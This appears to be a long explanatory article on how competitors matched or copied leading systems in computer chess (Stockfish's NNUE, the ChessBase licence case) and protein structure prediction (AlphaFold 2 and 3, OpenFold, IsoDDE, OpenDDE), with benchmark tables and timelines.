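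Training also took little compute. The network learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's search gave to millions of positions, so it could estimate immediately what had previously required some search. One person or a small group could train a strong network in a few days. AlphaZero had needed thousands of TPUs because it started from random play, whereas NNUE learned from a superhuman engine.

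### How much strength the network added

Stockfish's developers added the NNUE evaluation to the official code on 6 August 2020. They test changes by running tens of thousands of fast games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers. Their announcement included two such results for NNUE against the old evaluation, and slower games at TCEC later gave a similar figure.

| Match | Games | Conditions | Winner's score | Elo difference |
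| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNUE against the old evaluation | 60,000 | 10 seconds a game plus 0.1 a move, one thread | 63% | 93 |
| NNUE against the old evaluation | 40,000 | 20 seconds a game plus 0.2 a move, eight threads | 63% | 89 |
| NNUE against the old evaluation, TCEC | 100 | TCEC's 88-core server | 61% | 78 |
| Leela against the old Stockfish, TCEC | 100 | Leela on four V100 graphics processors | 59% | 63 |

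The TCEC match results come from *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2020). Results from 100 games could easily be off by 40 or 50 Elo, so they show only that the gain carried over to powerful hardware and slower games. The change also seems to have come just in time, since Leela was pulling ahead of the old Stockfish.

One earlier test found almost no gain from NNUE. In a 600-game Chess.com tournament, Leela, Stockfish 11 and a version of Stockfish with NNUE finished nearly level. The tournament took place under different conditions and before the official merge, when volunteers were still improving the networks quickly. The developers' 100,000 games are much better evidence about the version they adopted.

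Stockfish 12, the first official release with NNUE, followed in September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts it about 130 Elo above Stockfish 11, for an expected score of 68%. According to Stockfish's release notes, it would win at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. This cancels most of the first-move advantage, so a moderate difference in strength can produce a very lopsided count.

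Other developers copied NNUE at once, because the code was open and easy to separate from the rest of the program. The engine Igel switched to NNUE midway through the TCEC season that had begun on the day of the merge, and won promotion from its division with ten more wins than losses.

NNUE came from shogi programmers, but DeepMind's method did reach Stockfish later, through Leela. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the Leela team supplied billions of positions with Leela's evaluations. The developers trained a larger network on these and on billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated. Stockfish's announcement calls the free use of these datasets essential to the progress. The dependence has since grown. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. AlphaZero's approach has therefore helped produce Stockfish's training data, but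 the engine still runs its own kind of search.

For three years the developers kept the hand-written evaluation alongside the network, mainly for positions where one side was so far ahead in material that a fast, rough estimate was enough. They deleted it in July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it. Such functions encoded decades of human chess knowledge, but by then they added almost nothing to the strongest engine. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that the hand-written evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and that removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each.

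Stockfish has won every TCEC season since July 2020. In the latest, from January to April 2026, it beat an engine called Reckless 59–41 for its twelfth title in a row and nineteenth overall, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless, a relative newcomer, kept Leela out of the superfinal. After the 2025 season, Chessdom counted at least six engines that could compete for a superfinal place, up from about three in earlier years. Stockfish has stayed ahead for six years even though anyone can copy all of its code and weights. Copying a release doesn't give a rival the large pool of volunteers and computers that the project uses to keep improving the engine.

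### ChessBase and the attempt to sell a modified Stockfish

ChessBase, the company behind Deep Fritz, tried to turn this shared work into its own product when it began selling Fat Fritz 2 in February 2021. The Stockfish and Leela teams objected that the engine was Stockfish with minimal changes, mainly a different neural network, and that ChessBase had made false claims about the engine's strength. Within about two weeks, partly in response, the Stockfish project released Stockfish 13 as a free download.

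Stockfish's developers publish it under the General Public License, which allows companies to sell it, modified or not. A seller must release the source code of its version under the same licence and tell customers about their rights. Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* accused the company of hiding where key parts of two products came from. One was Houdini 6, which ChessBase had presented for years as an original engine. Houdini had been one of Stockfish's main rivals and finished second to it in the TCEC superfinals of 2016 and early 2018.

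The developers declared that ChessBase had lost its licence, and in July 2021 two of them, Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued in Munich to enforce this. *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* reports that at a hearing in July 2022 the judge confirmed that the developers could end the licence of a company that broke its terms. FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022) describes the suit as one of the first to involve permanently ending a particular party's free-software licence.

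The two sides settled on 7 November 2022. ChessBase admitted it had broken the licence with both products, and agreed not to distribute Stockfish in any form for a year, except to customers downloading something they had already bought. It paid no damages, and each side covered its own legal costs, according to ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022). The settlement also named a non-profit, the Software Freedom Conservancy, to check the source code of any later ChessBase product that included Stockfish.

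Stockfish, which was free, may have been almost as good all along, so it is unclear how much of an edge ChessBase had. Even if Fat Fritz 2 had been much stronger, the licence would have required ChessBase to publish its changes to the code, and Stockfish's developers could have adopted any that helped. A company that wanted to keep its improvements secret would have had to write its own engine or use its modified Stockfish only in-house.

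## How quickly did other groups match AlphaFold 2?

Go and chess programs can generate their own training data by playing games, but a program that predicts protein structures has to learn from structures that biologists have determined in the laboratory, often after months or years of work on each one. All of AlphaFold 2's input data are freely available, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, so DeepMind did not have the lasting advantage that private data could have given it.

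A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, and they have collected billions of sequences, but by 2021 they had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of all of a protein's atoms except hydrogen from its sequence.

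Much of the evidence for a protein's structure comes from related proteins, often in other species. A multiple sequence alignment lists their sequences in rows, with corresponding amino acids in the same column. Suppose the 20th and 85th amino acids touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one larger may spoil the fit unless the other becomes smaller, so these two columns tend to change together as the protein evolves. A program can use such pairs of columns to work out which parts of the chain are close in space. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that this worked badly for many years because two positions can also vary together without touching. From about 2010, methods that analysed all pairs at once were much better at identifying the pairs that touch, and deep learning brought another large improvement from 2017.

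### The CASP contest of 2020

Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods on proteins whose structures are not yet public. The organisers send out the sequences, and research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which group made which prediction.

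The main score, GDT_TS, looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid. After laying the predicted structure over the real one, the assessors count how many of these atoms are close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of atoms within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is their average, 82. A random structure scores about 20, and one with the right overall shape about 50. The organisers treat scores above 90 as competitive with experiment, since experimental structures contain errors too.

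DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 CASP contest. By the next contest, CASP14 in 2020, other groups had passed its 2018 level, and some offered their improved programs as public servers (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). The first AlphaFold's lead lasted two years at most, but by then DeepMind had built a completely different system.

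AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in CASP14. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and another group did better on only four. The runner-up was David Baker's group at the University of Washington. The table compares the two on measures from Jumper and colleagues, *Protein Structure Prediction* and *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. The TM-score also measures similarity, with a maximum of 1, and the z-score is the number of standard deviations above the average entry.

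| CASP14 measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Average TM-score, 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Average z-score | 2.65 | 1.00 |

The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the group, still anonymous to him, had cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, offered a test that would rule this out. Their laboratory had X-ray data for a protein from a cell membrane but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so no known structure could have leaked. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction, which scored about 80. The next best groups' predictions scored about 55.

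### What the Baker group rebuilt from a talk

The organisers and DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) made the result public on 30 November 2020. DeepMind outlined its design at the CASP14 conference, but published no paper or code for another seven and a half months. In the meantime the Baker group built its own system, RoseTTAFold. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features of AlphaFold 2 that they knew from the conference:

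- It takes in the whole alignment, where earlier programs had used statistics calculated from it.
- It uses attention, which lets the network relate distant parts of the chain directly.
- It has two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between pairs of amino acids, and passes information back and forth between them.
- A later stage adjusts the coordinates of the atoms themselves, using a type of network whose predictions don't depend on which way the protein is facing.
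- Training is end to end, so errors in the final structure lead to changes in the weights of every layer.

This left much open, and the group tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. A two-track version did considerably better than trRosetta, the program that had placed second for the group in CASP14. The group then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates. RoseTTAFold updates sequences, distances and coordinates together, whereas AlphaFold 2 works on the coordinates only after it has finished with the other two. An early estimate of the shape can therefore change how RoseTTAFold processes the alignment.

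RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy on the CASP14 targets but did not match it. It clearly beat every other method that Baek and colleagues compared, though they made this comparison after the contest. CAMEO, a service that tests prediction servers every week on structures about to become public, also tested RoseTTAFold blind. On 69 medium and hard targets from May and June 2021, it beat all the other servers, but AlphaFold 2 was not among them.

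Baek and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining gap: their GPUs had too little memory for larger models, DeepMind's design or training objective may have been better, and DeepMind had used far more computing on each prediction. For a protein of under 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed about an hour and a half to search the databases and ten minutes on one gaming GPU, whereas DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days. The extra computing probably explains little of the gap, because Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate without a step that repeated much of the calculation and averaged the results. Without that step, a protein of 384 amino acids took about a minute on one GPU.

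RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but good enough for some purposes. Crystallographers often need a roughly correct model of a protein before they can interpret their X-ray data. Baek and colleagues used RoseTTAFold's predictions to solve four data sets that could not be solved with known structures. Predictions from trRosetta solved none of them. RoseTTAFold could also predict how two or three proteins fit together, which DeepMind's paper left for a future system.

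### What DeepMind gave away

Both papers appeared on 15 July 2021, and both groups released their code and weights. DeepMind had had AlphaFold 2 since at least the contest in mid-2020, so it had about a year of exclusive use. That period ended because DeepMind published its system, before anyone else had built an equal one.

The paper described much that Baek and colleagues' five points left out. For example, AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and the entries have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C. The network therefore updates each entry using the other two sides of many such triangles. It also refines its predicted structure over several rounds by feeding it back in as input.

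DeepMind used self-distillation to get more out of the limited experimental data. It trained a network on known structures, then used that network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins and kept only the confident predictions. It then trained the final network from scratch on both sets, drawing three-quarters of the examples from the predictions. The final network was considerably more accurate than one trained on experimental structures alone.

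Training one AlphaFold 2 network took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, or roughly four core-years, and needed far less hardware than training AlphaZero had. Many universities and companies could have afforded the final training run, though DeepMind must also have used a lot of computing on designs it rejected.

DeepMind also gave away predictions, which meant many biologists never had to run the program. It opened a public database with the European Bioinformatics Institute in July 2021, starting with a few hundred thousand structures, and a year later the database covered nearly every catalogued protein. The licence on the program's weights ruled out commercial use until January 2022, so companies had to wait longer for full access.

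Biologists soon used the two programs together. *Where to From Here?* describes a search that combined RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold to screen 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins for pairs that bind to each other. The search found 106 previously unidentified assemblies.

Other groups therefore got AlphaFold 2's full accuracy mostly because DeepMind released the system. Rivals had produced a useful substitute on their own by July 2021, but no one can know how long they would have needed to match AlphaFold 2. After the release they had much less reason to try, since anyone could download the better program. If we judged by their slow progress with independent designs after 2021, we would overestimate how long DeepMind could have stayed ahead by keeping its system secret.

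### Why others still had to retrain the model

DeepMind's release let others run AlphaFold 2 but not train a new version, because it left out the training code and the alignments for the training proteins. With the weights alone, users could change the program only in limited ways. Changing the size of a layer, for example, requires training new weights. DeepMind made AlphaFold-Multimer, then the best program for protein complexes, by retraining AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins that bind together. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenFold* that for a while only DeepMind could make new versions of this kind.

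OpenFold is a rewritten version of AlphaFold 2 that includes the training code. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's weights, which made the rewrite much easier to check. The developers could load the weights into OpenFold, run both programs on the same protein and compare the results part by part. For most parts, OpenFold's documentation sets a target difference of no more than 0.0001. The Facebook team that rebuilt AlphaZero for Go had no such check.

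The developers also had to rebuild the training set. The experimental structures were public, but the program needs an alignment for each protein, and making one means searching databases of up to billions of sequences. According to the documentation, this takes a very long time even for a small number of proteins. The OpenFold team published about 400,000 alignments as OpenProteinSet, so other groups no longer have to repeat the searches. About 132,000 proteins in the training set have experimental structures. For another 270,000, the team used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures for self-distillation.

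The finished OpenFold model was about as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Ahdritz and colleagues tested both on nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, using a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones. OpenFold averaged 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.913.

OpenFold's developers worked from DeepMind's published code and trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions, so it is not a pure reproduction. They could have made such predictions with a first network of their own, as DeepMind had, but that would have taken more computing. OpenFold shows that outsiders could retrain the system once they had the full design, but not how long they would have needed to find that design themselves.

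OpenFold's journal paper came out in May 2024, nearly three years after DeepMind's release, but the model was ready much earlier. Its developers were training it in mid-2022, during the next CASP contest, and posted a preprint that November.

| Date | Event | Time since the CASP14 result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2020 | CASP14 result | – |
| 15 July 2021 | DeepMind and the Baker group publish papers, code and weights | 7½ months |
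| January 2022 | DeepMind allows commercial use of the weights | about 14 months |
| May–July 2022 | OpenFold is in training during CASP15 | 17–20 months |
| November 2022 | OpenFold preprint | nearly 24 months |
| May 2024 | OpenFold journal paper | 41 months |

The retrained model therefore came at most 16 months after DeepMind's paper, and two years after the CASP14 result. Using the 2024 publication date would add a year and a half of writing and peer review.

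Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, but the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours and 95% after 2,500. A group with modest computing power could therefore test a new design with a short run and do a full run only if the design looked promising. The rest of the training still helped, partly by removing chemically impossible details such as overlapping atoms.

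The developers also trained versions on far fewer proteins, without any predictions from AlphaFold 2. A version trained on 10,000 proteins, 7.6% of the experimental set, scored above 0.81, while a version trained on all the data peaked at 0.83. A version trained on only 1,000 proteins scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, although the test proteins were different.

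The variety of shapes mattered more than the number of proteins. Training on about 6,400 proteins from a tenth of the known fold types gave worse results than training on 5,000 chosen at random. But two versions, one trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices and the other almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets, each scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain both.

These experiments suggest that most of AlphaFold 2's advantage came from its design. If so, keeping the design secret would have protected DeepMind more than a larger private collection of structures would have. The small versions have limits that aren't visible in the average score. For example, Ahdritz and colleagues note that these versions did not learn the less common structural elements.

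### Who led the field in 2022

At the CASP15 contest in 2022, eighteen months after DeepMind's result, no group had matched that result with an independent design. DeepMind did not take part. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the most successful methods for single proteins used the released AlphaFold 2 or DeepMind's later updates. The next best method was the original RoseTTAFold. Programs that used language models trained on protein sequences, partly in the hope of doing without alignments, did not perform well.

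Groups in this field already commonly adopted whatever was publicly available. For the membrane protein that Lupas and colleagues contributed in 2020, eleven of the twenty highest-ranked groups submitted a prediction from a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, some after making small changes.

The leading groups of 2022 improved on the public version of AlphaFold 2. Another participant had run that version with its standard settings as a baseline, and the best entries beat it by 10 points or more on about a third of the targets. They did so mainly by generating many more candidate structures for each protein, and most also used customised alignments. DeepMind later ran the same targets internally at the organisers' request and got results very similar to those of the best entries. The leaders had therefore matched DeepMind using its own system, and the techniques that put them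 ahead of other groups were easy to copy.

Progress was much faster on protein complexes. The share of targets with a high-quality prediction rose from under 10% in 2020 to over 60% in 2022, again mostly through methods built on AlphaFold 2. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* (2023) reports that the top groups beat the standard AlphaFold-Multimer, in part by trying more candidates and using richer alignments. Predictions for complexes with antibodies remained poor.

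In CASP15, older methods still did better than deep learning on two related problems, predicting RNA structures and predicting how small molecules such as drugs bind to proteins, so having AlphaFold 2 did not guarantee a lead on either. By 2022 no group had much of an edge in predicting the structures of single proteins, but they all depended on a system from one company, DeepMind, which could choose to release less of its next system, as it initially did with AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

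## What happened when the developer withheld the model or the method?

DeepMind held back more of AlphaFold 3 than it had of AlphaFold 2. It built the program with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that their parent, Alphabet, had spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Their paper, published in *Nature* in May 2024, described the method in depth but did not include code or weights. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited daily predictions and banned commercial use. The site offered only a short list of small molecules, so chemists could not try out new drugs on it.

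In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs withheld the method as well. It published test results for a stronger system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), but said almost nothing about how it works. Rivals therefore had scores to aim for but lacked the kind of method description they had in 2024.

### How AlphaFold 3 works

AlphaFold 3 does co-folding, which means it predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. AlphaFold 2 works in units of amino acids, which a drug does not have. As seongokryu explains in *Protein AI Series Part 4*, AlphaFold 3 gives one "token" to each amino acid, each unit of DNA or RNA, and each atom of a drug. A protein of 100 amino acids with a 30-atom drug therefore has 130 tokens.

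Like AlphaFold 2, the program keeps a table with an entry for every pair, here 130 × 130 = 16,900 entries, each a list of 128 numbers. A network called the Pairformer refines the table in 48 successive blocks. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, then places the atoms. It starts from random positions and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the table.

Because the starting positions are random, each run gives a somewhat different structure. Users can generate many structures and keep the one with the highest confidence score, so a program's accuracy depends partly on how many they generate.

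### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the paper

At least three groups released their own versions before DeepMind released any code.

| Date | Program and developer | What the developer released | Licence | Months since the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | HelixFold3, Baidu | Code and weights | Non-commercial | 3 |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, Chai Discovery | Weights and prediction code, no training code | Apache 2.0, allows commercial use | 4 |
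| October 2024 | Protenix, ByteDance | Weights and training code | Stricter than Boltz-1's | 5 |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3, DeepMind | Prediction code, weights on request | Academic use only | 6 |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, MIT | Weights and training code | MIT, allows commercial use | 6 |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3 preview, OpenFold | Weights, training code and data | Apache 2.0 | 17 |
| February 2026 | Protenix-v1, ByteDance | Code and weights | Apache 2.0 | 21 |

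The restrictions gave rivals a reason to do this work, which they had mostly lacked once they could download AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 remained closed to drug companies even after November 2024, and scalingbiotech's *Open source protein models* lists Bayer, Roche, Novo Nordisk and Bristol Myers Squibb among the members of the OpenFold consortium.

Whether these programs matched AlphaFold 3 depends on the task. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes them as close to fully matching it. The OpenFold3 preview matched it on RNA, and according to seongokryu, no other open program had done so. But 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, OpenFold3's own report still ranked AlphaFold 3 first on tests with small molecules.

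Antibodies were harder. An antibody develops within one animal's lifetime, so it and its target have no shared evolutionary history from which a program could infer where they touch. The usual measure of success here is DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a prediction reproduces the interface between two molecules:

DockQ = [F + 1 / (1 + (i/1.5)²) + 1 / (1 + (L/8.5)²)] / 3

F is the share of the true contacts that the prediction contains. The error i is the typical distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and true positions of the backbone atoms near the interface. L is the same kind of error for the whole smaller molecule, measured after aligning the larger one with its true position.

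The DockQ success rate is the share of interfaces for which the program's top-ranked prediction scores above 0.23. This standard is lenient, since a prediction with 30% of the contacts, an interface error of 3 Å and an overall error of 17 Å scores (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.233, and counts as a success. Scores above 0.8 count as high quality.

*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several copies of AlphaFold 3 on 164 newly published complexes of antibodies with their targets. Chai-1 succeeded on 16.7% of the interfaces, OpenFold3 on 21.9%, Boltz-1 on 25.0% and Protenix-v1 on 50.0%. On the antibody part of an older test set, FoldBench, Protenix-v1 scored 48.5% and AlphaFold 3 scored 48.8%. The early copies were therefore probably far behind AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, and the first open program known to match it did so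 after 21 months. Hua and colleagues were presenting a competing program, but Isomorphic Labs found a similar gap when it compared AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1.

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had already shown results from an unfinished version in October 2023, without explaining the method. Counting from that first demonstration adds seven months to every lag in the table.

The followers also went beyond AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, predicts binding affinity (how strongly a molecule sticks to a protein), while AlphaFold 3 predicts only where the molecule sits. Drug designers need to know both, since many molecules fit into a protein's pocket but bind too weakly to have any effect.

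### What Isomorphic Labs claimed for IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs published its 27-page report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, on 10 February 2026. The table gives the report's main results as they appear in the trade press article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
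| Runs N' Poses, pairs least like the training data | Correct position of the small molecule | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| FoldBench, small molecules | Correct position of the small molecule | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| FoldBench, antibodies | DockQ above 0.23 | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes | DockQ above 0.8 | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| FEP+ 4, binding affinity | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | Physics-based method: 0.78 |
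| OpenFE, binding affinity | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | Physics-based method: 0.72 |
| CASP16, binding affinity | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |

Runs N' Poses sorts pairs of a protein and a small molecule by how similar they are to the programs' training examples. A program can do well on familiar pairs partly by drawing on similar training examples. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's score on the least familiar pairs, which are more relevant to new drugs. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, told *Nature* (reprinted in *Scientific American*) that this was "the really hard problem" and that Isomorphic must have done something quite new.

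The physics-based method in the table is free-energy perturbation, which simulates gradually changing one candidate molecule into another to calculate how much more strongly one binds. It takes a lot of computing and normally needs an experimental structure of the protein. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), IsoDDE needs no such structure and runs at a fraction of the time and cost. The company says IsoDDE can also be more accurate, but its lead is clear on only one of the two tests. On the other, OpenFE, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.73 against 0.72.

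IsoDDE can also look for places on a protein where a drug might bind, using only the amino acid sequence. When Isomorphic tested this on the protein cereblon, IsoDDE located both a binding pocket that had been known for years and a hidden one that researchers had only just found. It still did poorly on hidden pockets in general, scoring 0.17 out of 1, though an established program scored only 0.10.

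Nobody outside the company and its partners can run IsoDDE, so these results are hard to check. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, by amorehead, points out that even paid online access would have let other researchers test the claims. In August 2026, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* still described the results as reported by the company and not independently replicated.

The affinity results are also open to doubt. If the training data included some of the test molecules, or close relatives of them, the program could score well without having learned anything general. Patsnap Synapse quotes the computational chemist Pat Walters, who says that this kind of leak happens very easily with such models, and that Isomorphic did not describe how it separated training data from test data.

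Another company, Deep Origin (2026), claims in a press release that it presented comparable results on Runs N' Poses in August 2025, six months before Isomorphic's report. Its docking program combines machine learning with a physical model of the atoms. Docking programs usually start from a known protein structure, whereas IsoDDE predicts the protein and the small molecule together, so the two scores may measure different abilities. Deep Origin's result, like Isomorphic's, is a company's own claim.

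### Does private data explain the results?

If IsoDDE's lead came from private data, a rival could know the whole method and still fail to match the system. Rivals could more easily close a lead that came from the design or from more computing.

Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' unpublished structures. Outsiders could not tell how much any such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, thought private data had not been essential. His own team was still finding many improvements with public data. Corso now leads Boltz, a company that competes with Isomorphic, so he has a reason to think rivals can catch up, but he was also well placed to know what public data could do.

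Isomorphic's answers left the question open. Its president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and credited a mixture of computing, data and algorithms. He also said the company had other versions of IsoDDE, some for work with partners, that used different data from the version in the report. A colleague listed public data, synthetic data and data the company would try to license.

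Seongokryu is more definite and attributes the lead to private experimental data, more computing, training on several tasks at once, and picking the best of 1,000 runs. Isomorphic has not confirmed this list, and the 1,000 runs can't account for the main antibody result, because IsoDDE achieved it with fewer. In that result, 39% of its predictions were high-quality, more than twice AlphaFold 3's share. With 1,000 runs, IsoDDE's share rose to 59%.

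### OpenDDE's answer in under five months

By 4 July 2026, 144 days after Isomorphic's report, a group called Aureka AI Research had released the Open Drug Discovery Engine (OpenDDE), with its weights and training code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Hua and colleagues report in their paper that it reached "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy".

OpenDDE builds on Protenix-v1 and OpenFold3, which both followed AlphaFold 3. Its main change is a larger Pairformer, in which each entry of the pair table holds 384 numbers instead of 128. According to Hua and colleagues, this roughly triples the number of weights in the Pairformer and means running it takes about nine times as much computation. OpenDDE also splits each amino acid into its backbone and its side chain before placing the atoms, and its training rewards surfaces that fit together without gaps or collisions. The developers have not yet worked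 out how much each change contributes.

They trained the model in stages with a changing mixture of data. The table leaves out a short stage that trained only the program's estimates of its own confidence.

| Stage | Experimental structures of all kinds | Extra antibody structures | Structures predicted by other programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| I | 50% | 0% | 50% |
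| II | 35% | 3% | 62% |
| III | 40% | 8% | 52% |
| IV | 40% | 13% | 47% |

The training order was meant to teach the model accurate details from experiments first, then add a wider variety of shapes, then return to the best data. Many of the predicted structures came from DeepMind's public AlphaFold database or from sets that OpenFold had released, and the antibody structures came from a public collection. OpenDDE therefore got most of the way to IsoDDE's reported antibody score without private data, which supports Corso's view for antibodies. The result is not evidence either way for small molecules, where OpenDDE is much weaker.

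Training took 400 GPUs for six weeks and 64 newer ones for another week:

400 × 42 × 24 + 64 × 7 × 24 ≈ 414,000 GPU-hours

OpenFold's retraining of AlphaFold 2 used about 50,000, though on different hardware. Preparing the data took five more weeks on 80 GPUs. If these steps ran one after the other, they took up 12 of the 20 weeks after Isomorphic's report, so the developers may have begun planning before they saw it. The training probably came after the report, because it used a set of predicted complexes that other researchers described in a preprint only in March 2026.

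Hua and colleagues also plotted antibody scores against the scale of training for OpenDDE, AlphaFold 3, SeedFold, ESMFold2 and two versions of Protenix. They measured scale by the number of tokens processed in training, and also by that number multiplied by the number of weights. OpenDDE has 655 million weights and processed about 20 billion tokens. Scores rise with scale on both measures, quickly at first and then more slowly. The developers conclude that more computing and data will bring further gains, and they plan a model with over a billion weights.

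This is weaker evidence than a scaling experiment in which one group trains the same design at several sizes. The six programs differ in design and data as well as size, and newer ones tend to be both larger and better designed, so the curve can't show how much OpenDDE would have gained from size alone.

### How close is OpenDDE to IsoDDE?

The paper's curve also shows OpenDDE behind IsoDDE, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. On FoldBench's antibodies, OpenDDE's reported score is 70.0% and IsoDDE's is 75.6%. OpenDDE has closed about four-fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, which is impressive. Hua and colleagues could not run IsoDDE, so they compared their own measurements with Isomorphic's published numbers.

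OpenDDE's success rate on FoldBench was about 62% with one random starting point (a "seed") per interface and about 73% with a large number of seeds. Its gap to IsoDDE could therefore be 3 points or 14, depending on how many seeds each program gets.

OpenDDE often produces a good structure but fails to pick it. When Hua and colleagues used the true structure to choose the best of hundreds of candidates, success rose above 90%. Users don't have the true structure, but a better way to rank the candidates could achieve some of this gain.

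OpenDDE is well behind IsoDDE on small molecules. It scored 60.1% on that part of FoldBench, compared with 76.0% for IsoDDE and 64.9% for AlphaFold 3. More than two years after the AlphaFold 3 paper, OpenDDE had far surpassed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies but was still slightly worse at placing drugs. Hua and colleagues say they do not claim OpenDDE is suited to docking small molecules or ranking them by affinity, which it doesn't predict at all. The claim of "IsoDDE-level" accuracy therefore covers only part of what Isomorphic reported.

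### Tests by other groups

Tamarind Bio reran OpenDDE and two other new programs, Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2, on two sets of antibodies in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. Protenix-v2 is ByteDance's April 2026 successor to Protenix-v1. ESMFold2, from June, uses a language model trained on protein sequences. The table compares success rates on FoldBench from three sources.

| Program | Hua and colleagues | Isomorphic Labs | Tamarind Bio |
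| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 3 | 48.8% | 47.9% | 47.9% (published score) |
| Protenix-v2 | – | – | 67.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 58.1% | – | 71.1% |
| OpenDDE | 70.0% | – | 76.1% |
| IsoDDE | – | 75.6% | – |

OpenDDE scored higher than IsoDDE in Tamarind's test, but these numbers can't settle which is better. Tamarind's score for ESMFold2 is 13 points higher than the OpenDDE paper's score for it on the same benchmark, so the number of tries and other settings evidently change scores by more than the gap between OpenDDE and IsoDDE. The test set also has only 172 interfaces, so chance alone could shift a score near 75% by about 6 points either way.

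Tamarind's other test set contains only structures newer than September 2021, the cut-off for the training data. AlphaFold 3's published score on this set is 60.9%. OpenDDE scored 64.5%, a version of it specialised for antibodies scored 68.2%, and ESMFold2 scored 65.5%. Protenix-v2 scored below AlphaFold 3, at 58.2%. OpenDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 is less than 4 points on this set, compared with 28 points on FoldBench.

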